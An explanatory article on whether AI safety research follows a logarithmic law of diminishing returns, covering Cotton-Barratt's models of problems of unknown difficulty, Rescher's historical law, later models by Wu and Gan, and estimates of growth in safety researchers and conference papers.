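# Diminishing returns to AI safety research and the logarithmic model of progress

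## What the model claims and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophic harm from them. Like most research, it seems to have diminishing returns: the more of it people have already done, the less another year of work adds. How quickly the returns diminish now matters in practice, because AI systems do part of the work of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI companies already report faster internal research from using them. If AI labour multiplies the amount of safety research by ten or a hundred, the gain in safety will depend on how quickly the returns diminish.

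Under the logarithmic model, every doubling of research effort produces roughly the same amount of progress. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, and a hundredfold increase is between six and seven, so a very large rise in effort produces a moderate rise in progress. The model is rough, and most of the evidence for it comes from fields other than AI safety.

### The formula

In symbols:

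P = a + k · log₂(R)

R is a field's research effort to date, measured in researcher-years. One researcher-year is a year of full-time work by one researcher of some standard skill. P is progress, in a unit that one has to choose. The logarithm log₂(R) is the number of times 1 must double to reach R, so it is 3 when R is 8 and almost 10 when R is 1,000. The constant k is the progress that one doubling of effort brings. The constant a is the value of P at one researcher-year, and it only sets where the progress scale starts.

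Suppose a field gains one unit of progress as its total research effort grows from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years. The next unit takes another 2,000 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 4,000. When the field has gained ten units, the total is a little over a million researcher-years, half of them for the tenth unit.

Between any two dates the gain is k · log₂(R₂/R₁). The constant a cancels, so effort affects the gain only through the ratio of its later level to its earlier one. Counting in researcher-years or researcher-months therefore gives the same gain, and so does a count that misses half the researchers at both dates. The gain will be wrong if the count misses a larger share of researchers at one date than at the other.

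One more researcher-year adds progress proportional to 1/R, where R is the number of researcher-years already completed, so it adds half as much to a field with 2,000 as to a field with 1,000. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easy gains first. Tadepalli points out that in AI nobody can find the same idea twice, and that developers have already made some of the easy improvements, such as deleting duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Those examples come from work on making AI more capable, and it is much less clear whether safety research has already used up its easy ideas.

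The formula cannot hold for all values of R. At very small R the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, and at large R it rises without limit, while a probability of success, for instance, cannot exceed 100 percent. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) collects a series of posts that present the rule as a first approximation. In the post devoted to it, Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote benefits as proportional to the logarithm of resources plus a constant. He claimed this only for fields with many dissimilar problems and only "over a reasonable range". He expected returns to be higher than the rule gives at the very start of a field and lower near its end.

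### The flow and the stock of effort

The R in the formula is a stock, meaning all the effort made so far. The effort made in a single year is a flow. Headcounts and budgets are usually flows, so they must be added up over the years to give R.

A hypothetical field has accumulated a stock of 1,000 researcher-years of work and has 500 full-time researchers. If the headcount stays at 500, the stock reaches 2,000 after two years, 4,000 after six and 8,000 after fourteen. Each doubling is one unit of progress, so progress slows under a constant workforce, with successive units taking two, four and eight years.

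For steady progress, effort has to grow exponentially. If the stock starts at R₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it is R₀ · 2^(t/d), and the formula becomes

P = a + k · log₂(R₀) + (k/d) · t

which is a straight line in time, with a slope of k/d units a year. If k is one unit and effort doubles every two years, the field gains half a unit a year for as long as the doubling goes on. It is enough for the yearly flow to double at a regular pace: recent years soon make up most of the total, and the stock then doubles at nearly the same pace as the flow.

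This result also offers a way to estimate k from history. Cotton-Barratt illustrates it with medical research. If investment rises by 3 percent a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3 percent increase in total effort corresponds to about 0.6 months of additional healthy life. At 3 percent a year, effort doubles in about 23 years, so k is roughly 14 months of healthy life per doubling. The method requires a measure of progress as reliable as life expectancy, and it means assuming research caused the whole gain.

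A sudden jump in the flow has a different effect from steady growth. Suppose AI labour raises the invented field's yearly effort from 500 researcher-years to 5,000 and holds it there. The first unit of progress now takes about ten weeks instead of two years. After two years the stock is 11,000 instead of 2,000, which is about 3.5 units of progress instead of 1. After six years it is 31,000 instead of 4,000, or about 5 units instead of 2. The lead over the unassisted field keeps widening but can never exceed log₂(10), about 3.3 units. Most of the gain from the tenfold increase comes early, and progress then keeps slowing, as it does with any constant workforce.

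Adding up researcher-years leaves out some effects that fuller models include. People who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work. Tadepalli's equation for AI progress has a term for this, and when it applies, doubling the research done at a given moment less than doubles the speed of progress. A thousand researcher-years squeezed into one year would then achieve less than the same thousand spread over ten. This matters especially for AI labour, which could arrive in large amounts over a short time. Old work can also lose its value. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a stock of safety research that may shrink as paradigms change and earlier results stop being relevant, which would make the useful stock smaller than the sum of past effort (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work).

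### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more able or cheaper to run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides an AI company's computing power, or compute, among capabilities research, safety research and paying customers, which all compete for the same chips. Chips assigned to capabilities go towards building more powerful systems and trying out new techniques, and chips assigned to safety go towards lowering the risk that those systems do damage. Gan's starting allocation gives 50 percent of compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Gan assumes these shares but compares them with a figure from the AI developer Anthropic, which reported using about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026.

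The line between safety and capabilities research is blurred. Some genuine safety work also makes models more capable, and an outsider who watches how a company uses its chips will find it hard to tell the two apart. Any count of "safety researchers" has the same problem.

The distinction between safety and capabilities research matters here partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. For capabilities research, Tadepalli asks how many times the efficiency of AI systems doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. People can measure efficiency, at least approximately, as the output from a given amount of compute, but they have no comparable measure for safety. The distinction also matters because the two kinds of progress interact. More capable systems can do more damage, so even if safety improves steadily, the world may end up less protected if capabilities grow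 faster.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher inferred the law from history. First-rate discoveries had come at a roughly constant rate while the resources of science grew exponentially, which implies that the total number of discoveries grows with the logarithm of resources. Rescher also concluded that discovery slows down when the economy stops growing and resources no longer rise exponentially. Discovery slows in the same way in the field with 500 researchers.

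Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring effort by manpower and results by the number of first-rate contributors. The law held up except in the early phases of a discipline, where a square-root law did better. Under a square-root law, each doubling of effort adds about 1.4 times as much progress as the doubling before it. If the first doubling adds one unit under both laws, ten doublings add about 75 units under the square-root law and 10 under the logarithmic law. AI safety is a young field, so the exception may well apply to it. Wagner-Döbler also found that the relation between effort and results fluctuated a good deal over time, which suggests that the smooth curve describes long periods better than single decades. The number of eminent contributors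 is also at best a loose proxy for progress.

Cotton-Barratt began with a theoretical model of how the difficulty of problems varies and found that it predicted logarithmic returns. He learned of Rescher's work only after that prediction gave him better search terms. He then looked for cases that fit, and one was the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States. That number had followed a roughly straight line while resources grew exponentially, though he allowed that there might be other causes.

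He wanted to compare causes that a donor or a government might fund, and related ideas spread among people with the same interest. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes how that careers-advice organisation redefined the "solvability" of a problem as the percentage of it that doubling the resources would solve. If progress on a problem is slow, a doubling might solve only 1 percent more of it. Solvability in this sense is in effect a definition of k, and *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that the definition suggests something like logarithmic returns.

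Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the logarithmic model to AI safety. There P is the chance of solving the safety problem, and R is the total amount of past and future work, adjusted for relevance. He compared preparing for human-level AI within twenty years with preparing for it in the fifty years after that. His colleagues' median guesses were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and that the late case would attract ten times as much work in total. Because the value of extra effort falls as 1/R, the smaller amount of work favours the early case, and the product of the three factors (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) makes extra effort there about three times as valuable. He had only a handful of guesses for each number, and those for the amount of work ranged from 1.4 to 30. A second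 version of the model, in which work today attracts more work later, favoured the late case.

Later models of safety research also include diminishing returns but use other curves and inputs. Cook and Corlouer use yearly spending as the input, and the chance of success in their model follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle of the range. Gan uses the share of compute that goes to safety. In that model, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has square-root returns, so raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

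Gan's unit of progress gives P a definite meaning. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, and a fixed addition to knowledge always cuts the hazard by the same proportion. If each doubling of research effort halved the hazard, a hundredfold increase in effort would cut it to a hundredth. Gan's model does not imply a return that large, and its figure for the productivity of safety research comes from a judgement about risk, not from data. The model also does not reduce to the logarithmic formula. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory that keeps its safety share fixed gains knowledge at a constant rate whether or not its compute is growing, whereas under the formula the gains slow down once effort stops growing exponentially.

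No published work appears to measure safety progress in doublings of AI-weighted research effort, meaning human work plus the human equivalent of AI work. In the closest work, which is on capabilities, Tadepalli expresses AI labour in researcher-equivalents and defines returns per doubling of cumulative effort.

### The parts that a forecast needs

A forecast of safety progress therefore has to combine parts that different people developed for different purposes:

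1. a reason to expect a logarithm and not some other curve with diminishing returns;
2. a count of the effort that goes into safety, whether in researchers, papers or money;
3. a rate for converting AI labour into human labour;
4. a decision about whether it is effort or spending that has to double;
5. a measured size for the returns, which at present has to come from capabilities research;
6. grounds for thinking that safety research follows the same curve;
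7. a growth rate for effort, which the formula turns into a rate of progress;
8. a comparison of that rate with the progress of capabilities.

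## Why each doubling of effort might buy the same progress

The logarithm is one of many curves with diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt gave two theoretical reasons for choosing it, one for a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows and one for a field with many problems. In both cases difficulty can vary by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so it is natural to measure effort in doublings.

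### One problem of unknown difficulty

Giving every child a laptop would be expensive, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can estimate, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much effort it would take to develop an economical fusion reactor or prove the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt gives each such problem a threshold, D. People solve the problem completely once they have put in D units of effort, and achieve nothing before then.

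Such a problem goes from unsolved to solved in a single jump. "Progress" here therefore has to mean the probability that the problem has been solved by a given point, as judged by someone who does not know D. The curve is smooth and shows diminishing returns only because that person is uncertain where the jump will come.

Cotton-Barratt considers someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, this person should put no more than 30 percent probability on any range from X to 10X. Such beliefs would usually form a broad, smooth peak on a logarithmic scale. He approximates this shape with a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on that scale, from x, the lowest plausible difficulty, to y, the highest. D is then equally likely to fall within any doubling of difficulty between x and y. The approximation is crude, but in the example he draws it is rarely wrong by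 much more than a factor of two over the central range.

The chance of success by the time effort reaches z is then the share of the box that lies below z:

P(success by z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is 1,000,000. The box covers 13.3 doublings, so each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 500,000 to 1,000,000. A box that passes the 30 percent test must cover at least 3.3 orders of magnitude, so a doubling can add at most about 9 points. Anyone who expects much more than that is claiming to know something about how hard the problem is.

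These probabilities apply at the outset and change if the work fails. If 10,000 researcher-years pass without a solution, half of the box is ruled out. The other half covers 6.6 doublings, so the next doubling has about a 15 percent chance of success. After 100,000 researcher-years without a solution, that chance rises to 30 percent. The chance that one more researcher-year brings a solution still falls, from about 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 230,000, because the next doubling takes ten times as much work.

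The rise from 15 to 30 percent comes only from the upper edge of the box, since an unsolved problem with a known maximum difficulty must be getting closer to its solution. Someone with no idea of the problem's scale would have no such upper edge. The Global Priorities Project post shows that for this person, after z units of effort have failed, D follows a Pareto distribution, whose long tail thins out as a power of the difficulty. One more unit of effort then has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, where α sets how quickly the tail thins. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI.

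Both approaches make the value of extra effort fall as 1/z, but they differ after long stretches of failure. With α at 0.22, the Pareto distribution matches the box at 10,000 researcher-years, giving the next doubling a 14 percent chance of success. That chance is still 14 percent after 100,000 researcher-years of failure, and it never changes. Judged from the start, each doubling adds about 14 percent less to the probability of success than the one before, so the returns are slightly worse than logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt leans towards the box because it is easier to say how hard a problem might plausibly be than to guess a value for α.

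The box is a poor model when people already know something about how much work a problem needs. If a project needs 1,000 units of routine work as well as a piece of unknown difficulty, success is impossible below 1,000 units and may be quite likely just above it. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, returns may be roughly logarithmic at lower levels of effort, but success is guaranteed at 100,000. Researchers can also often see that a solution is not close. An extra $100 spent on fusion today will not produce a reactor today, although both the box and the Pareto distribution give it a small chance.

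A more serious difficulty is that the problem may have no solution. When a reader asked about this, Cotton-Barratt suggested multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. If that probability is 50 percent in the example above, a doubling at the outset adds 3.8 percentage points instead of 7.5. Failure is then also evidence that no solution exists. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the probability that one exists has dropped to a third, and the next doubling has a 5 percent chance of finding it instead of 15 percent. After 100,000 researcher-years, the chance is 6 percent instead of 30 percent. Even moderate doubt about whether a solution exists therefore removes most of the encouragement that people who have worked for a long time without success could take from the box.

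### A field of many problems

A research field usually has many problems of very different kinds and can progress gradually. Cotton-Barratt argues that in such a field, actual progress, not just expected progress, will grow roughly logarithmically with effort. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easier ones, and that no single benefit dwarfs the rest.

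The argument is simplest if researchers always solve the easiest remaining problem. Suppose ten problems take about 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000. The groups then take 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years in total. Because benefit does not depend on difficulty, each group yields about the same total benefit. Each equal step of progress therefore takes ten times as much effort as the last, so progress grows with the logarithm of effort.

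Researchers do not know exactly how hard each problem is, and they also care about how much a solution is worth. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. This ratio also varies over several orders of magnitude, so the same argument applies, though perhaps over a different range of effort. With no knowledge, they might work on every unsolved problem at once, giving each an equal share of effort. Real behaviour should lie somewhere between these two strategies, so Cotton-Barratt uses them as bounds.

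He tried out the parallel strategy in a spreadsheet. His field has 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort, and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest takes about 125. Solving them all takes 2,610 units (he gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem). With equal benefits, the easiest problem always has the best ratio of benefit to cost, so those two strategies coincide. His set-up implies these results:

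| Effort spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

When researchers take the easiest problem first, successive doublings add 9, 11, 13, 13, 14 and 14 problems. The gain settles at a constant, as the logarithmic law requires. The exact relation is

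problems solved = 14.2 · log₂(1 + R/20)

where R is the effort spent. When R is well below 20 this is close to a straight line, because the first few problems are almost equally easy and each takes about one unit. Early doublings therefore add more than the doublings before them, which helps to explain why a young field might do better than the logarithm. The end of the field is different. Only ten problems are left after 1,600 units, so the next doubling cannot add the usual fourteen.

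Working on the problems in parallel gives slower results at first, because every problem must receive one unit of effort before anyone solves the easiest. After that, successive doublings solve 15, 17, 18 and 22 more problems, so returns fall more slowly than they would under a logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt compares how much the value of one extra unit falls between 1,000 and 2,000 units. It would halve under logarithmic returns, but it falls only by a factor of 1.4 in his parallel case.

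After about the eightieth solution, each further problem takes less additional effort than the last, because researchers share the same effort among fewer problems, each of which has already received much of the work it needs. The hundredth takes only 6 more units, because researchers have already spent 119 on it. Cotton-Barratt suspects this speed-up is an artefact of the model. It might describe a project with a fixed list of cases, such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics, but in most fields more work seems to raise more questions. With 200 problems at the same spacing, the drop between 1,000 and 2,000 units is a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic value of 2.

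Heavy-tailed benefits weaken the argument more. If one discovery is worth far more than all the others, the field's returns will jump when someone makes it, and the model of a single problem will describe the field better. A correlation between difficulty and benefit changes the shape of the whole curve. Cotton-Barratt allows that in some areas the simplest breakthroughs bring the largest benefits, in which case returns fall faster than logarithmically. Harder problems can also be worth more. If a problem that is a hundred times as hard is worth ten times as much, each group in the example with forty problems yields about 3.2 times the benefit of the group before it, and over a long enough range total benefit grows with the square root of effort. A forecaster who assumes logarithmic returns therefore also assumes that the hard problems are not systematically the important ones, which would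 need checking for any particular field.

### Other distributions and other curves

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* puts the logarithm on a continuum with other laws. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* sorts ways of spending money by their cost-effectiveness q, meaning the good done per dollar, and asks how many dollars a funder could spend at each level. It assumes a power law,

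S(q) = k · q^p

with p below −1. Here S(q) is the density of dollars that a funder can spend at cost-effectiveness q. There are few ways to spend money very well and an enormous number of ways to spend it badly.

A funder who starts with the best opportunities and works downwards has, on reaching level q, spent an amount E proportional to q^(p+1). Turning this around gives the value of the next dollar, which is proportional to E^(−η), where

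η = 1/(−p − 1)

Returns of this kind are called isoelastic, which means that each doubling of spending divides the value of the next dollar by the same factor, 2^η. If p is −2, η is 1 and the total benefit grows with the logarithm of spending. If p is −3, η is one half and the total grows with the square root of spending. If p is −1.5, η is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling.

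The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has used more than one of these values. In 2021 it modelled the returns to funding through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with η at 0.375, which means each doubling adds about 1.5 times as much as the last. In a later post it described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking.

In the comments, Cotton-Barratt at first thought that his assumption of log-uniform difficulty was fundamentally different from a power law. The post's writer replied that if one re-sorts Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems by cost-effectiveness, the available spending follows an inverse-square law, which is the case where p is −2. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but still leaned towards the log-uniform model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. For opportunities to fund research, he thought a Pareto distribution might be correct, since there could be a lot of mediocre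 research to pay for, especially once a funder advertises. If mediocre opportunities are plentiful enough to make p lower than −2, returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, although most of the extra money buys work that does little good per dollar.

### Returns to searching for ideas

Logarithmic returns can also come from searching for a good idea, without any assumption about a stock of problems. Suppose a researcher generates many independent proposals and keeps the best. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds a little less than the one before, so returns are slightly worse than logarithmic. The quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically for any distribution in which very good proposals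 become rare at least exponentially fast.

Planning ahead gives a similar result. If there are ten options at every step, looking one step further multiplies the work by ten, so the depth of the plan grows with the logarithm of effort. Each doubling of effort adds about 0.30 of a step. A planner with the judgement to narrow the ten options to three gains about 0.63 of a step per doubling, roughly twice as much. Better judgement therefore raises k in the basic formula, but the curve is still logarithmic.

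Returns can be better than logarithmic. If the quality of proposals has a heavy enough tail, the best of n proposals can improve as a power of n, such as its square root, when n is large. The researcher must also be able to recognise the exceptional proposal without trying them all, which may be the harder condition to meet. Returns to planning improve if each further step is worth more than the last. But if each line of inquiry is less promising than the one before by a constant factor, returns are worse than logarithmic, because the total contribution has a ceiling.

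### Bad approaches and hard problems

Cotton-Barratt's models treat all effort on a problem as interchangeable, but a researcher can spend years on an approach that cannot work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this possibility. A solver spends a fixed amount of resources to think of a new approach, which has some probability of being valid. Only a valid approach can lead to a breakthrough, which comes at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Until then, the solver cannot tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

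If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of effort and then abandon it. In the smoothed version of the model, which has a continuous range of approaches, this policy makes the chance of a breakthrough in the next month the same after ten years of failure as it was at the beginning. The total chance of success still levels off as it nears 100 percent, but it doesn't grow logarithmically with effort. The kind of diminishing returns Cotton-Barratt describes arises only if the solver is uncertain how hard the problem is.

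Two possible levels of difficulty are also not enough to make each doubling of effort add the same chance of success. Suppose a problem is equally likely to take 100 or 10,000 researcher-years on average, with a constant chance of success per year in each case. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 400 to 800 adds fewer than 3, because by then an easy problem would almost certainly have been solved. Going from 3,200 to 6,400 adds 10. The gains from each doubling become about equal only if there are many possible levels of difficulty, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This supports Cotton-Barratt's view that his sharp threshold for success is a harmless simplification, but the result depends heavily on how wide and smooth the spread is.

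Wu finds that when the solver does not know how hard the problem is, the best policy includes returning to earlier approaches. In one numerical example, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The solver works on one approach until time 1.06, on a second until 2.12, and then on both together until 2.25 before starting a third. Returning to the first approach makes sense because failure on the second makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem an early failure is weaker evidence that the approach was bad. As more approaches fail, the solver should put more effort into each of them before looking for another.

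The most important consequence for the logarithmic model is that the number of approaches matters as well as the amount of effort. With a fixed set of approaches, the chance of success has a ceiling that no amount of work can raise. In the smoothed version, if the set contains one valid approach on average, the ceiling is 63 percent, because there is a 37 percent chance that it contains none. The solver also learns surprisingly little about how hard the problem is from a long failure on a fixed set. As the failure continues, the solver becomes convinced that the approaches were all flawed, and the estimate of difficulty gradually returns to its starting value. In the box model, by contrast, 10,000 researcher-years of failure prove that the difficulty exceeds 10,000. Inferring difficulty from failure in this way is only safe if researchers spread the work over many approaches.

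### The historical evidence

Rescher inferred his law from history, but he also offered a mechanism. *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) compares science to exploration outwards from familiar conditions towards extreme temperatures, pressures and energies. Scientists reach each new region with a new generation of instruments, roughly ten times as capable as the last in some respect. Once they have made the major discoveries within its reach, they need the next generation, which takes far more effort. Returns are logarithmic if each generation requires a fixed multiple of the effort behind the previous one and leads to about as many major discoveries. Cotton-Barratt thinks this explanation applies only in fairly restricted domains.

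Rescher's figures rest on a weak measure of progress. A review of one of his later books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his observation that 80 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive, yet substantive innovation had not sped up. Rescher judges a finding's importance by how much space it would take up in an ideal, systematic account of its subject, and by how often that account would cite it. The reviewer objects that in real journals authors sometimes cite a person at length because they think he is a charlatan. An ideal account avoids that problem, but whoever writes it must already have decided what is important. The number of "first-rate" discoveries could also stay constant while real progress speeds up, if people raise the standard for first-rate work as a field grows.

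The record of new drug approvals in the United States avoids some of this, because a regulator decides what counts. But anything that made each new drug steadily more expensive would also keep approvals on a straight line while spending grew exponentially. Stricter trial requirements could do this even if good ideas were not running out. An essay in an OECD book describes related work by Bloom and colleagues, who measured medical research effort by the number of articles or clinical trials and its results by years of life saved. They found that constant research effort produced steadily smaller improvements. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but a square-root law would also produce steadily smaller improvements.

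Cotton-Barratt's other main example is the experience curve. The cost of making a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. If the percentage is 20, ten doublings cut the cost to about 11 percent of its original level. He explains the pattern by assuming that manufacturers' effort to learn is proportional to how much they produce, and that improvements multiply, so that two improvements cut the cost to a quarter if each alone would halve it. Logarithmic returns then give the same number of improvements for every doubling, and so the same percentage fall in cost.

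If semiconductor production also grows exponentially, the explanation extends to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. On Cotton-Barratt's account, the same underlying process made chips improve exponentially and drug approvals rise linearly, because improvements to chips multiply while new drugs add up. He acknowledges that his explanation depends partly on each of his assumptions. The chip example also fits the logarithmic law only if one measures progress in percentages, as growth economists do. If one measured it in dollars saved per unit, each doubling of production would bring a smaller gain than the last.

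Wagner-Döbler's data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics provide the most direct test. He found a square-root law in young disciplines, as expected if a field's early problems are about equally easy or if harder problems are also more valuable. He found no difference between the two subjects, which is hard to explain by Rescher's mechanism because mathematicians then did not depend on ever more expensive instruments. Differences in how hard problems are could explain the pattern in both.

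*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* also reports that the higher the standard for counting a contribution, the more slowly the count grows with effort. The relation was roughly logarithmic for first-rate contributors in a mature discipline, while returns were constant or increasing for new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics. Whether the same mathematicians had sharply diminishing returns over the same century therefore depends on which achievements one counts as progress.

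## Counting researchers, papers and money

The choice of what to count matters for effort as much as for progress. Nobody records how many researcher-years go into AI safety, so anyone estimating R has to rely on public evidence such as staff lists, publications and budgets. These sources leave out the work that AI systems do. Even for human work, different series give growth rates from about 20 percent a year to more than 100 percent.

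### Headcounts of safety researchers

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which lists 70 organisations that do technical safety research and estimates the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. Stephen McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He estimated that the 67 organisations still active in 2025 had 604 FTEs. The largest were the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 and the AI company Anthropic with 40. Fifty-five of the 70 had ten people or fewer, so an error of two or three people in each would change the total a good deal. His second list, of 49 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy, came to 500 FTEs.

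McAleese estimated past researcher numbers from the technical list by assuming that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. An exponential curve fitted to these estimates grows by 21 percent a year, doubling every 3.6 years. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 researchers at the time, while the model gives about 50. McAleese agreed that the model was too high. For example, it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. If the early estimates are too high, the true growth rate is probably above 21 percent.

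McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), gave 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. An increase from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26 percent a year, but the two lists are not comparable. The 300 included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, whom he had found by checking who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research. The 2025 list has no such category. Without them, the 2022 count falls to 220 and growth rises to 40 percent a year, though some of the 80 may belong to groups on the newer list.

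The 2025 list also contains many organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier count. Adding up all listed organisations founded by 2022, still assuming constant size, gives 386 FTEs for that year instead of 300. This implies growth of only 16 percent a year since then, which is too low for the same reason as the 21 percent. The evidence for these three years is therefore compatible with annual growth anywhere from 16 to 40 percent, and the 26 percent estimate falls near the middle of that range mostly by chance.

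Two other estimates are close to this. In 2022 McAleese modelled each organisation as having grown steadily from nothing, which gave overall growth of 28 percent a year. His fitted curve reached only about 200 people in 2022, however, a third below his own count. That same year, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that the technical field had about 100 researchers, up from about 30 in 2017, which is growth of 27 percent a year. Todd's total is a third of McAleese's count, but his growth rate still holds if both his figures miss the same share of researchers.

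McAleese's figures may be least complete for the latest year. Another reader noticed that he always revised past years upwards. His figure for 2016, for example, had risen from under 50 to over 100. This could be because he tends to discover researchers several years after they start. The reader suggested that the true total could be 50 to 100 percent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese replied that the upward revisions came partly from adding organisations and partly from his new assumption of constant size. That assumption does not affect the 2025 figure, but the figure might still be missing organisations.

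Nobody appears to have repeated the full count in 2026. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. McAleese's list has 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

All these figures are annual, while the formula uses a cumulative total. Adding up McAleese's technical list year by year gives about 1,750 researcher-years by the end of 2022 and about 3,500 by the end of 2025. By this count, R doubled in three years.

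The non-technical total rose much faster, from 100 to 500, but is harder to interpret. A reader of the 2022 post had argued that the true figure then was nearer 55. McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data and described it as growth of about 30 percent a year, although a straight line does not have a constant percentage growth rate. Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" rose from 45 to over 300, so some of the increase is surely real. But the list includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Most of their work is not research, so it could reduce the risk from AI without adding to R.

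### Headcounts of capabilities researchers

No comparable list exists for capabilities research, and estimates of the number of researchers differ by orders of magnitude. Todd said more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities. McAleese thought the number was far lower, because he would include only people who advance the state of the art and leave out those in Todd's count who, for example, adapt an existing model to read X-rays. A reader of McAleese's 2025 post guessed from the growth of AI companies and machine-learning papers that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year.

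Company size is a poor guide to research effort, since AI companies also hire people to sell their products. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed job advertisements and found that over one year, sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. If hiring followed these advertisements, a forecaster who used total staff to measure capabilities research would overestimate its growth at both companies.

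### Publications

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts the safety papers at the three best known (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted 55,794 accepted papers into four classes, one of which was AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 9 papers as AI safety in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count had reached 999 before NeurIPS took place, which was 8.3 percent of the papers accepted so far that year. From 2019 to 2025 the number of safety papers doubled about every eleven months.

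*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) covered ten conferences, including some on language processing and AI ethics, to argue that safety research neglects harm to Black people. A language model screened 69,290 papers and classed 3,172 as safety papers. A second pass with more detailed instructions cut these to 2,182 by removing papers in which safety was only a side issue. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, which is 5.2 doublings, or growth of 107 percent a year. Growth in the conferences themselves accounts for only 1.5 of those doublings. The rest came from the rise in safety's share of accepted papers, from 0.5 to 6.4 percent.

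To check the labels, Silva ran a model from another developer on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98 percent of the decisions in the first screening. They agreed on only 85 percent of the decisions about whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper, and much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers passed. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements on this point. The labels therefore seem good enough to establish a rise this large, if one accepts the definition behind them.

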